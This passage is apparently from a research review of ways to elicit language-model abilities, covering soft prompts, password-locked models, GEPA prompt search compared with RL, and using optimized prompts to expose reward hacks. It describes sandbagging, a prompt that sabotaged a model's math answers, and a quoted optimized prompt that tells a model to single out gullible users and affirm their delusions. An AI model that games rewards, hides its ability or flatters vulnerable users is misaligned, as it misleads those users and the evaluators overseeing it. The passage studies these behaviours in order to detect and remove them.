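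The loss averages over every token, and many tokens in a chess record are easy to predict without knowing where the pieces are. A letter from a to h comes before a digit from 1 to 8, common openings recur, and a piece that has just moved often moves again. The test also supplies the real moves up to each point, so one error doesn't spoil the next prediction. To play a legal move, the model has to choose one of its own pieces and a square that piece can reach. In one of Nordby's samples, the 160M model with 1,024 vectors continued a real game with "d6d5", which is in the right format but illegal because d6 was empty.

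Nordby concludes that the model may have no significant chess ability, only components that help with surface features such as format. But the model may instead have some chess ability that the prompt could not connect to this notation. Nordby did not fine-tune the same models on the same games, which would have shown whether the soft prompt was the limiting factor. An evaluation of a dangerous skill could have the same problem if it measured only how well a model predicts expert text, so evaluators should also check whether the model's complete answers work.

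### Undoing chat training

One experiment does have a natural reference for a performance gap, the pretrained version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that also exists in a version trained to chat. Chat training made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.3097 to 2.3342. Nordby trained soft prompts to improve both versions at this task. With 64 vectors, the loss was 2.2935 for the chat version and 2.2848 for the pretrained one, which reduced the gap by about 64%, from 0.0245 to 0.0087.

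This agrees with the evidence from password-locked models that fine-tuning often makes changes that are easy to undo. Here, a soft prompt undid most of them without changing the weights. But the original difference was tiny, and an average over web text is a poor measure of whether a prompt has removed chat behaviour. The soft-prompted chat model still wrote dialogues far more often than the pretrained one, and was also more likely to play an objectionable assistant when instructed to.

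### Unstable training

Nordby had a single consumer graphics card and stopped most training runs before the loss levelled off, so the measured distances are unreliable. The 410M model did better at pathfinding with 16 vectors (a loss of 0.544) than with 64 (0.588), although the longer prompt should be able to do at least as well. With 64 vectors, the 70M model repeated a nine-token string almost perfectly but had a loss of 0.32 on a five-token one. Nordby used the same learning rate for every task and expects better settings and more compute to fix the five-token result.

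The number of vectors is also hard to compare across models of different sizes, because larger models usually have longer vectors. One vector has 512 numbers in the 70M model and 1,024 in the 410M model. If the larger model needs fewer vectors, that may partly be because each one can hold more information. The number of vectors is therefore a rough guide to how accessible a behaviour is, and only when the training has worked.

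### Can a model hide an ability from a soft prompt?

Nordby argues that a differentiable model "cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts", because gradient descent was able to train it. If this were true, a failed soft prompt would be strong evidence that the model lacked the ability. But pretraining used gradients to change the weights, while a soft prompt can change only the input. Even if some change to the weights produces a behaviour, there may be no input that does.

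Even when a suitable input exists, the gradient may not lead to it. Suppose a model's good answers depend on a lock that opens in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is large near the password and about −30 for all other prompts. The slope at −30 is about 10^(−13), so changing the vectors slightly makes almost no difference to the loss, and rounding errors could easily be larger than that difference. The locks that Tan, Le and Williams-King studied were easier to open because part of the password opened them partway. A developer or a training process could produce either kind.

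Lester and colleagues had already found that soft prompts can fail even on models that nobody has deliberately locked. The original T5 models learned to fill gaps in text, and every answer in their pretraining began with a special marker. Fine-tuning easily overcomes this habit, but with soft prompts the middle-sized models scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer. They copied part of the question or wrote nothing. Results varied little over three runs, so bad luck does not explain them. Soft prompts still worked well on the largest model. Lester and colleagues solved the problem for the others by training them further on ordinary text, for up to a tenth as many steps as the original pretraining.

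Nordby concedes part of this in a footnote. If a current model could keep underperforming at text prediction while training pushed against it, a soft prompt trained the same way might fail too, though it is unclear how a model could do this. None of Nordby's experiments used a model with a deliberately hidden ability, so password-locked models would be a good test.

### Can a soft prompt teach?

The opposite error is to credit the model with something the prompt supplied. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained single input vectors to make frozen models reproduce particular texts. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B accurately reproduced up to 1,568 tokens. A vector could also encode nearly 800 random tokens, which the model could not have known or guessed. A short soft prompt can therefore contain the equivalent of several pages of notes, or a list of answers.

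*Progressive Cramming* (2026) cautions against treating this as a dense store of meaning. It attributes the capacity to how easily the vector can steer the model through attention, and finds that deeper and wider models can reproduce more. So the frozen model does contribute, but it may be contributing a general ability to unpack information rather than the skill under test. Genewein and colleagues' finding that soft prefixes can work even in untrained networks supports this interpretation.

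Jiang and Wang got their highest score by training separate soft prompts for individual tasks. With these prompts, the agent completed 57.4% of 61 tasks, compared with 52.5% with the text instructions. But they trained the prompts on 61 successful attempts, apparently at those same tasks, so the prompts may have stored parts of the solutions.

Nordby's chess prompts had even more capacity to learn. Nordby generated each vector with a separate small neural network so that the prompt could vary with the players' ratings. For 512 vectors in the 70M model, these networks have about 34 million adjustable numbers, nearly half as many as the model itself. Nordby chose soft prompts because adapters might add new abilities, but a soft prompt with this many adjustable numbers could well add them too.

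Testing on new questions shows whether a prompt has stored the answers, but not whether it has taught the model a general rule. One could check for this by training a prompt of the same size on an untrained copy of the model. A similar improvement there would suggest that most of the ability came from the prompt. Reading the prompt is little help. Lester and colleagues found that the vectors often stayed close to the words they had started from, but could not otherwise interpret them. A person can see a dictionary pasted into a text prompt, but would probably not notice one in a soft prompt.

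## Text prompt search compared with reinforcement learning

Evaluators who can only send text to a model can't train a soft prompt, but they can use a program to search for a better text prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known comparison of such a search with RL, in which the prompts outperformed RL on five of six tasks. In later experiments with more RL rollouts and harder problems, the same kind of search achieved less than half of RL's gain.

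### How GRPO and GEPA learn

The RL algorithm in that comparison was GRPO. If r_i is the reward of rollout i in a group of attempts at the same question,

advantage of rollout i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 3 of 12 rollouts succeed and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 12 fail, or all 12 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a good step in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure, and only averaging over many rollouts separates good steps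 from mistakes.

GEPA keeps the weights fixed and rewrites prompts. It can handle systems that call the model several times with different prompts, for example one for writing a search query and another for summarising the results. It works like this:

1. Split the training examples into a feedback set and a comparison set, and score the starting prompts on every example in the comparison set.
2. Pick one of the candidates found so far, and one of its prompts to revise.
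3. Run the system on three examples from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, its answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. Show this record and the current prompt to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same three examples. If the score improves, add it to the pool and score it on the whole comparison set.
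6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of rollouts runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the comparison set.

In step 2, GEPA finds the candidates that score highest on at least one example, then drops any that another candidate equals or beats on every example. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1 and 2, prompt B solves 1, 2 and 3, and prompt C solves only question 4. B makes A redundant. B is best on three questions and C on one, so GEPA revises B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. C has the worst average, but it may contain an idea that the others lack. On four of the tasks, this rule gained 12.4 percentage points over the starting prompts. Always revising the prompt with the best average gained 6.1, because that search tended to get stuck on one approach.

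The instructions for step 4 tell the language model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information" and put it in the prompt. The resulting prompt can therefore contain both instructions and reference material, which makes it hard to classify by Greenblatt and colleagues' standard that a reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. This problem arises in one of Agrawal and colleagues' side experiments, in which GPT-4o had to write programs for a new type of AMD chip. When an attempt failed, the feedback included relevant passages from the technical manuals. Average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4% to 31%, and GPT-4o reached 27% with a single final prompt, without looking anything up. Some of that improvement must have come from the manuals.

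### The comparison on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks using Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers require several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer requires finding all the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise constraints on its output. In PUPA, a trusted model has to get help from an untrusted one without revealing personal information. The other two tasks are competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and a broader set of mathematics problems. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

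| Task | Starting prompts | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.8% | 3,936 |

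GEPA's average lead over GRPO is about 6 percentage points. The original abstract gives the largest lead as 20%, but the table shows 19 points, on HotpotQA, and the 2026 conference version of *GEPA* uses 19. The abstract's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. IFBench is a strange task for measuring efficiency, because GRPO left the model slightly worse on it than before training. GEPA's average rollout budget was about a sixth of GRPO's.

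GRPO gained only 3.7 points on average, so the comparison depends on how well Agrawal and colleagues ran it. They trained a rank-16 adapter for 500 steps, each with 12 rollouts on each of 4 questions, using at most 150 training examples per task. They tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, and stopped early if validation scores suggested it. They accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500, the weights changed only 25 times in the whole run, but "steps" here may mean smaller batches. They note that other researchers have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. To check whether the adapter was limiting GRPO, they also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer, and GEPA's lead was similar.

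The starting prompts also favoured GEPA, because they left out instructions that GEPA could add in words but GRPO had to teach through rewards alone. The starting prompt for the second search in HotpotQA told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary, but didn't explain that a first search had already taken place. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini explains this and tells the model to search for whatever the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. Any competent engineer would have included some of this from the start.

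GRPO's one win is uncertain too. The AIME test has 30 questions, and the model answered each one five times, so the 6-point difference is 9 answers out of 150. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested GEPA on the same six tasks and also found a large average gain for Qwen3 8B, from 51.1% to 62.5%. But in that study the model scored 47.3% on AIME 2025 before any optimization, well above the 38.0% it reached after GRPO in the original study. Some difference in the set-up, perhaps how long the model could reason, evidently affected the AIME score more than either optimizer did.

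### Longer RL runs on harder problems

Agrawal also co-wrote the later *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which gives prompts a more modest role. It alternates RL with GEPA so that the weights and the prompts adapt to each other. The paper says prompt optimization "cannot by itself typically match" the gains from changing the weights. Its RL algorithm, CISPO, compares rollouts within a group, as GRPO does.

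GEPA was run on the untrained Qwen3 8B to measure what prompts achieve alone. On CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of a program, GEPA raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while RL reached 41.4%. On a set of hard HoVer problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, while RL reached 19.7%. The prompts therefore achieved 0.40 of RL's gain on CodeIO and 0.44 on HoVer. A weak prompt writer probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because in the CodeIO experiments the prompt changes during joint training were suggested by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Qwen3 8B.

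RL had far more rollouts here than GRPO had in Agrawal and colleagues' runs. The CodeIO scores come from step 1,100, after about 282,000 rollouts at 256 per step, while each GRPO run used about 24,000.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested combinations of weights and prompts on 221 of the hard HoVer problems:

| Weights | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Found during joint training | 10.6% |
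| Trained by RL alone | Original | 16.4% |
| Trained by RL alone | Found by GEPA afterwards | 19.3% |
| Trained jointly with prompts | Original | 11.6% |
| Trained jointly with prompts | Optimized for the untrained model | 17.9% |
| Trained jointly with prompts | Found during joint training | 21.2% |

A prompt search added 2.9 points even after RL, so a trained model's score with its original prompt is not the highest it can reach. The effect is larger for the jointly trained weights, which score much lower than the weights from ordinary RL when tested with the original prompt but score highest with their own prompt. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model should therefore also search for a prompt that suits the new weights.

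Starting RL with a good prompt made little difference. When Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA, froze the resulting prompt, and then ran RL, the model scored 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on hard HoVer, about the same as with RL alone. RL alone eventually taught the model whatever the prompt had contributed. Giving GEPA more rollouts before the RL run did not help either.

On a set of mathematics problems, nearly all the gain from joint training came from changes to the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. Tiwari and colleagues connect this to the starting model, which they had trained from a base model themselves and which was worse at following instructions. Such a model may ignore parts of a long prompt, which limits how much a better prompt can help.

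Prompt search can also get RL started when the model almost never succeeds. On a graph-search task like the one Prakash and Buvanesh studied, RL alone earned almost no reward for about 250 steps, whereas training the prompt and weights together began to earn rewards after about 50. GEPA received feedback on where a proposed path went wrong, so it could add hints about the task to the prompt after a handful of failures. With the early prompts, the model solved only a few problems, but these gave RL some successes to reinforce. *P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also optimizes prompts and weights together, and identifies the collapse of advantages as a weakness of RL with automatically checked rewards.

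### Why some tasks respond to prompts and others don't

A prompt search can only improve if it can tell good prompts from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, work out when this is possible. Suppose a search tries N prompts on K questions and samples M answers to each question with each prompt. Let p be the probability that a given prompt leads to a correct answer on a given question. Then

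expected variance of the measured scores = (1 − 1/N) × average of p(1 − p)/(KM) + variance of the true scores

The first term is noise from sampling the answers. The second is the real difference between the prompts, which the search needs to detect. If each answer has an even chance of being correct, sampling one answer to each of 30 questions gives a prompt's score a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Measuring the difference between two prompts with a standard error of 1 point would require 5,000 answers from each.

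GEPA's first check of a new prompt uses only three examples. If each answer had a 50% chance of being correct under either prompt, the new prompt would still score higher than the old one 34% of the time. The larger comparison set catches many of these false improvements, but for AIME it contained only 45 questions.

Testing prompts on more questions reduces the noise in their average scores, but it can also shrink the real differences between those averages. A prompt that encourages algebra may help with one problem and hurt with another, so prompts that differ a lot on single questions can have almost the same average. Gao and colleagues found this pattern on AIME. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with the others, so adding questions does not shrink the differences in this way.

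Their experiments support this. They first used all 30 questions from AIME 2024 as training data, both for GEPA and for a prompt writer trained with RL. The RL changed only the model that writes the prompts, not the model that answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2025 barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.9% with GEPA's prompt and 47.2% with the trained writer's. Gao and colleagues then trained the writer on two questions, chosen because scores on them varied most between prompts. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026.

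The successful prompt instructs the model to write down its unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends. Like the short openings that Wang, Dravid and colleagues found, it seems to bring out a way of reasoning the model already has. GEPA's prompt instead contained notes on particular geometry problems from the training set.

A search that shows no improvement on a reasoning task may therefore have missed a prompt that would have raised accuracy by 7 points. But the two-question method is not reliable. Another highly ranked pair of questions gave 50.1% on AIME 2025, training on one question gave 47.8% or 45.0%, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained at most 1.4 points. On IFBench, using all 64 training questions raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, while using one raised it only to 35.4%.

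GEPA did improve AIME scores in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, by 4.7 points for Qwen3 8B and 10 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Gao and colleagues used smaller models, which may be worse at applying mathematical advice. They also sampled 64 answers per question instead of five, so their scores are less noisy.

### Who writes the prompts

In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3 8B wrote its own prompts, so GEPA's advantage over GRPO did not come from a stronger model's knowledge. Several later studies suggest that the choice of model to write the prompts matters more than the search procedure.

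To test how much of GEPA is necessary, Chen tried a simpler method that gives a language model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt, scores the prompt on some validation questions and keeps the best one found. It doesn't examine mistakes or revise prompts. In a single run with GPT-4.1 Mini, it matched GEPA's average of about 61% over the six tasks with 55% fewer rollouts. Results differed by task. The simpler method did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer, while GEPA led on LiveBench-Math and by 6 points on HotpotQA. GEPA's use of traces seems to help more on tasks that require several steps of reasoning.

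*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) keeps the feedback but drops the pool of candidates. A teacher model reads the rollouts and repeatedly revises a single prompt. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. A good teacher apparently makes fewer bad revisions, so there is less need to keep alternative prompts. In interactive games, the two prompt searches did about equally well, but GRPO did better on some tasks that were less suited to prompting.

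A stronger model does not always write better prompts, though. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, used RL to train a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten attempts by another model, gpt-oss-20b, and write a prompt for it. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, gpt-oss-20b scored about 35% with a plain prompt. Its score rose to about 40% with prompts from the 9-billion-parameter model before this training, 45% with prompts from the much larger gpt-5.6-sol, and 52% with prompts from the trained model. The trained model also beat GEPA with gpt-5.6-sol proposing the revisions, on Enigmata and on a set of hard reasoning problems. It did worse on block-stacking puzzles, where it scored 47%, GEPA scored 51%, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 58%.

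Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b improves when it reasons for longer, and ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. Some of the gain may therefore come from prompts that make the model reason more, which an evaluator could also do by raising the setting. They also found many questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, whatever the prompt, and removed them from the training data but not the test data.

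Prompts have a practical advantage for an evaluator with only black-box access, because they can be developed on one model and used on another. The trained writer improved models six times larger than the one used in its training. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Chang and Chen also found that prompts transferred, especially between models of the same family.

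### When the search makes the model look worse

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5% after GEPA revised the prompt. Their own method, VISTA, reached 87.6% from the same start. VISTA uses separate agents to propose explanations for the failures and to rewrite the prompt, tests several explanations in parallel, and sometimes restarts at random. Someone who had run only GEPA could have concluded that the model could solve few of these problems.

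GEPA can sometimes recover from a bad starting prompt. *ESPO* (2026) reports tests on seven datasets with deliberately weak prompts, such as an instruction to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. GEPA raised the average score from 31.1% to 70.9%, and ESPO, which diagnoses errors in a more structured way, raised it to 74.7%. Adding worked examples without fixing the instruction lowered the score slightly, from 31.1% to 29.7%. GEPA can probably recover when the failures show what is wrong with the prompt. If the language model that reads the failures misdiagnoses the problem, each revision may fix something irrelevant. Running the search from several different starting prompts is an easy safeguard.

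Harmless-looking text in a prompt can hide much of a model's ability. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions to the prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 without changing the task. Trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins reduced the score from 76% to 10%. With this trivia added, the model usually ended its response with a placeholder containing the words "final answer" instead of the actual answer. Reading a few transcripts would have revealed the problem, but someone who saw only the score could have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

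Prompts can also fit the training examples too closely. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA run on command-line tasks in which the agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and 195 after the second. Much of the added text was lessons about particular tasks, and the prompt from the first set hurt performance on the second. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a variant of GEPA that merges candidates lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench from 36.9% to 28.2%, and Chen found a similar drop. The IFBench test uses constraints that don't appear in the training data, so a prompt tuned to the training constraints can lower the score. Evaluators should compare the final prompt with the original on fresh questions and keep whichever does better.

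### Learning quickly and reaching a high score

GEPA usually needs far fewer rollouts than RL to make progress. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, it took between 243 and 1,179 rollouts to match GRPO's best validation score, depending on the task. One reason is that GEPA can use more detailed feedback. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks where its lead was largest, GEPA received a list of the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a number. A sentence of advice in the prompt can also change the model's behaviour on every question, whereas RL has to reach the same strategy by trial and error.

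This doesn't show which method would score higher with an unlimited budget. A prompt can quickly convey the lessons that are easy to put into words, but further searching may then add little. On the hard HoVer problems, prompts alone stayed near 10% while RL reached almost twice that. Tiwari and colleagues also estimated ceilings by fitting curves to the validation scores. Joint training had the higher ceiling on all three tasks, but the estimates are rough. For example, RL's estimated ceiling on hard HoVer was 17.3%, below the 19.7% its best checkpoint had reached.

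The table shows the performance gap recovered in the two studies that report scores for prompt search and for RL on the same model. It uses unrounded scores where available. Comparing the two HoVer rows explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Prompts gained more on the ordinary problems than on the hard ones, but the ratio differs mainly because RL gained 3.3 points in one study and 17.1 in the other. If joint training replaces RL as the reference, the values for CodeIO and hard HoVer fall to 0.35 and 0.37. On HotpotQA, RL gained only one point, so the value of 20 is almost no evidence of how well prompts work.

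| Study | Task | Gain from prompt search (points) | Gain from RL (points) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | HotpotQA | 20.0 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | HoVer | 17.0 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | PUPA | 11.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | LiveBench-Math | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 0.44 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | IFBench | 1.7 | −1.0 | Not meaningful |
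| Agrawal and colleagues | Average of the six | 9.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | CodeIO | 7.4 | 18.6 | 0.40 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Hard HoVer problems | 7.5 | 17.1 | 0.44 |

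## Can prompt search find the reward hacks that training finds?

If prompt search found the same exploits of a flawed reward as RL, developers could read them in the prompt instead of inferring them from a trained model's behaviour. In one 2026 study, optimized prompts clearly described exploits that researchers had planted, but earned less reward than RL on two of three tasks. In another 2026 study, RL found more loopholes than simpler searches did in real regulations, but not in invented rules.

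### Prompt searches that game their scores

Prompt search can find an exploit that nobody planted. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automated prompt change raised a judge model's acceptance rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

How often this happens depends on the search method. In *PrefPO* (2026), a language model checked optimized prompts for instructions that gamed the grading criteria. It flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, which revises prompts using a language model's written criticism, and 37% of those from the paper's own method. Some of these flags were probably false alarms, since the checker also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts. It flagged one of those, a request for business ideas for developing regions, because it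 considered the instruction to answer in English an unnecessary restriction.

### Three tasks with flawed rewards

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared RL with GEPA, the search in which a language model reads attempts and rewrites the prompt. They used three tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made exploitable.

The first consists of multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model earns reward for following the hint if there is one and for answering correctly otherwise. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers. If it ignores the hints, it earns no reward on the hinted questions and 80% of the possible reward on the others, for an average of 40%. If it follows them, its average reward rises to 90%, but its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%.

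In the second task, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that someone is spying on them. The model also sees "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show whether the user followed AI advice without question or checked it with professionals. The model is rewarded for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users but not those of sceptical users, so it benefits from working out who is gullible. The design was inspired by earlier research, some of it by Carroll, on how training on user feedback can make models sycophantic.

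In the third task, the model builds a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair forms a phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticizes the chain. Another language model call grades the chain after reading the criticism. If the criticism mentions a weak link, the grader may reject it, so the model scores higher by insisting that every link is good.

A model can exploit all three rewards without reasoning about it in writing. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks like these because they expected a trained model's written reasoning to reveal less about the exploit. Cheating on a programming task usually requires planning, which tends to show up in the reasoning, so optimized prompts may have less of an advantage for such exploits.

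### What the prompts reveal

The researchers compared prompted and RL-trained models that exploited the reward about equally often. Most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit. On all three tasks, the trained models' reasoning mentioned the exploit less consistently than the prompts did.

One prompt for the second task tells the model to search the user's memories and classify the person as a "Skeptic" or a "Believer". It lists signs of each, such as consulting doctors and lawyers for sceptics and acting on advice without review for believers. The model should tell sceptics that their suspicion is a delusion or a stress reaction, and tell believers that it is "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech". The prompt gives the example of a user who suspects that their tiles are tracking them. The model tells a sceptic about the brain's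 tendency to find patterns in noise, but tells a believer that industrial surveillance is well documented and that signal-blocking pouches would help. RL-trained models sometimes said in their reasoning that they did not believe the user's claims, but they very rarely mentioned treating users differently based on how trusting they were.

A prompt is also easier to check than a model's reasoning because it is a single document that applies to every input. The reasoning appears only when the model does a task, so someone who reads thousands of examples could still miss a strategy used only on rare inputs. GEPA's prompts contain a lot of irrelevant material, though. For example, the one for the second task also specifies short paragraphs, heavy use of bold and the form of the greeting. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method for removing text that doesn't contribute to the reward,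 and it left little more than the procedure for classifying users and the two kinds of reply.

Reading a prompt can also reveal an unexpected strategy that is not an exploit. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could query a channel for information that would help them make a safe decision. With GEPA's prompts, one small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to predict the hidden label from features it could already see, so it often succeeded without the channel. The label was not in the agent's observations or in GEPA's feedback, so the search had not copied it. The prompts listed the signals the model was using, which its success rate alone could not have shown.

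GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them as explanations of what earned reward. Gradient-based searches, by contrast, can find random-looking strings that change a model's behaviour. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" worked in an earlier experiment, but only because the researchers had edited the training data. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unintelligible prompt from GEPA and don't expect one unless someone trains the prompt writer to produce it. They also suggest improving the writer with RL. Singhal and colleagues' trained writer outperformed GEPA on some tasks, but rewarding a writer only for the resulting score doesn't specifically encourage clear explanations.

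Even a clear description doesn't help if the reader fails to recognise the exploit. In the study of regulations described below, the RL-trained model wrote its strategies in ordinary English. When the researchers asked the model itself whether these strategies were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of them. It usually recognised those that used explicit legal or ethical terms but often missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures or on interactions between institutions.

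### Removing the exploit from the prompt

Once an exploit is in a prompt, someone can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model for this, which they call prompt sanitization. In the shortened prompt for the second task, it removed the classification of users and the instructions for believers. The remaining instructions were to say that there was no scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and recommend help such as therapy.

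Sanitized prompts generally reduced exploitation and improved performance on the real task, while the flawed reward went down, as one would expect if the deletion worked. In the example with hints, a model that stopped following them would lose 50 points of reward and gain 40 points of accuracy. Optimized prompts also tend to include legitimate advice about how to find or present an answer, which sanitization can leave in place. RL has no comparable way to remove one strategy and keep the others. Monitoring a trained model's reasoning may show that it is exploiting the reward, but the developer then has to change the reward or train the model again.

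Sanitization sometimes removed the main description of the exploit but left other text that still encouraged it. On the hinted questions, some hints were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often, although the prompt did not mention copying. On the second task, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of exploitative answers can also encourage the exploit without explaining it. The models still exploited the reward less with the sanitized prompts than with the full ones.

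Biddulph and Carroll think a person could manage this problem by carefully checking any strange passages. That seems plausible for a single prompt, but a reader might overlook the jargon instruction because it looks like a harmless rule about style. Testing the sanitized prompt is more reliable than reading it. Wahi also recommends testing, because an instruction that is easy to read can still affect different inputs in ways that are hard to predict.

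### Exploits that the search misses

On two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as RL. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, and that RL, which makes many small updates, may find things that GEPA misses by making a few large changes. They also think better prompt writers or longer programs around the model could narrow the gap.

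However, a prompt can reveal an exploit without earning as much reward as RL. Suppose RL makes a model follow hints 95% of the time and the best prompt makes it do so 70% of the time. The prompt would earn less, but the developer would still learn to remove the hints from the training data. For this purpose, whether a search finds every major exploit matters more than how much of RL's reward it recovers. The three tasks provide limited evidence on that, because the researchers had planted an obvious flaw in each and knew what to look for. A real training environment might have several flaws, some much harder to find.

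A prompt may also fail to mention an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of the word-chain task, the instructions asked the model to examine its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism, even before optimization, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to hide flaws. The researchers solved this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, which made the untrained model more critical. A developer who wants to know what a reward encourages should therefore start with a model that doesn't already exploit it, or at least inspect what the model does with the original prompt, because an optimized prompt that doesn't mention an exploit might just mean that the model needed no instructions to use it.

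### Showing the search what RL learned

GEPA normally learns from attempts by the model it is prompting. If that model never tries an exploit, the prompt writer has to think of it without having seen it succeed. Biddulph and Carroll partly solved this by also showing the writer examples from a "teacher", a model already trained with RL on the same task. The writer then only had to work out what the teacher was doing and describe it.

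The teacher's examples raised the reward of GEPA's prompts and closed part of the gap to RL. They helped even without the teacher's reasoning, so the method might work with teachers that don't reason in writing or whose reasoning nobody can understand. The prompt for the second task begins with an instruction to match "Expert" performance, which suggests that it came from a search with a teacher. If so, the prompt may describe the exploit clearly partly because the search had a trained model to copy.

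This makes the method more useful for explaining a finished training run than for predicting one. Someone with an RL-trained model could use it to produce a readable description of the model's new behaviors. The description might be incomplete, because a prompt that reproduces most of the teacher's reward can leave out a strategy the teacher uses only occasionally. The prompt can also include traits that don't matter, as the instructions about bold text may show.

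### Loopholes in 72 simulated rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared RL with other searches for loopholes in regulations. They treat regulations as similar to rewards, because people can satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. They simulated 72 rule systems:

- 32 historical systems, based on real regulations with the amendments that later closed their loopholes removed
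- 20 synthetic systems, which a language model generated around a chosen type of loophole and people then checked
- 20 fictional systems, which move the synthetic ones to invented worlds, such as magical academies, but keep the same structure

RL trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, in ten iterations for each system. An iteration works like this:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and a list of prohibited strategies, then writes six plans in ordinary English.
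2. A second model works out which of a fixed set of actions each plan involves, estimates their consequences using rules that the first model can't see, and calculates a score.
3. Plans that break a prohibition get no reward. Other plans get 0.5, or 1 if they beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for their rank within the group.
4. RL makes the plans with higher rewards more likely.
5. For each successful exploit, the second model writes a new prohibition and adds it to the list.

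A judge model then compares the resulting strategies with the known loopholes, which the planning model never sees. Recall is the share of known loopholes that at least one strategy exploits.

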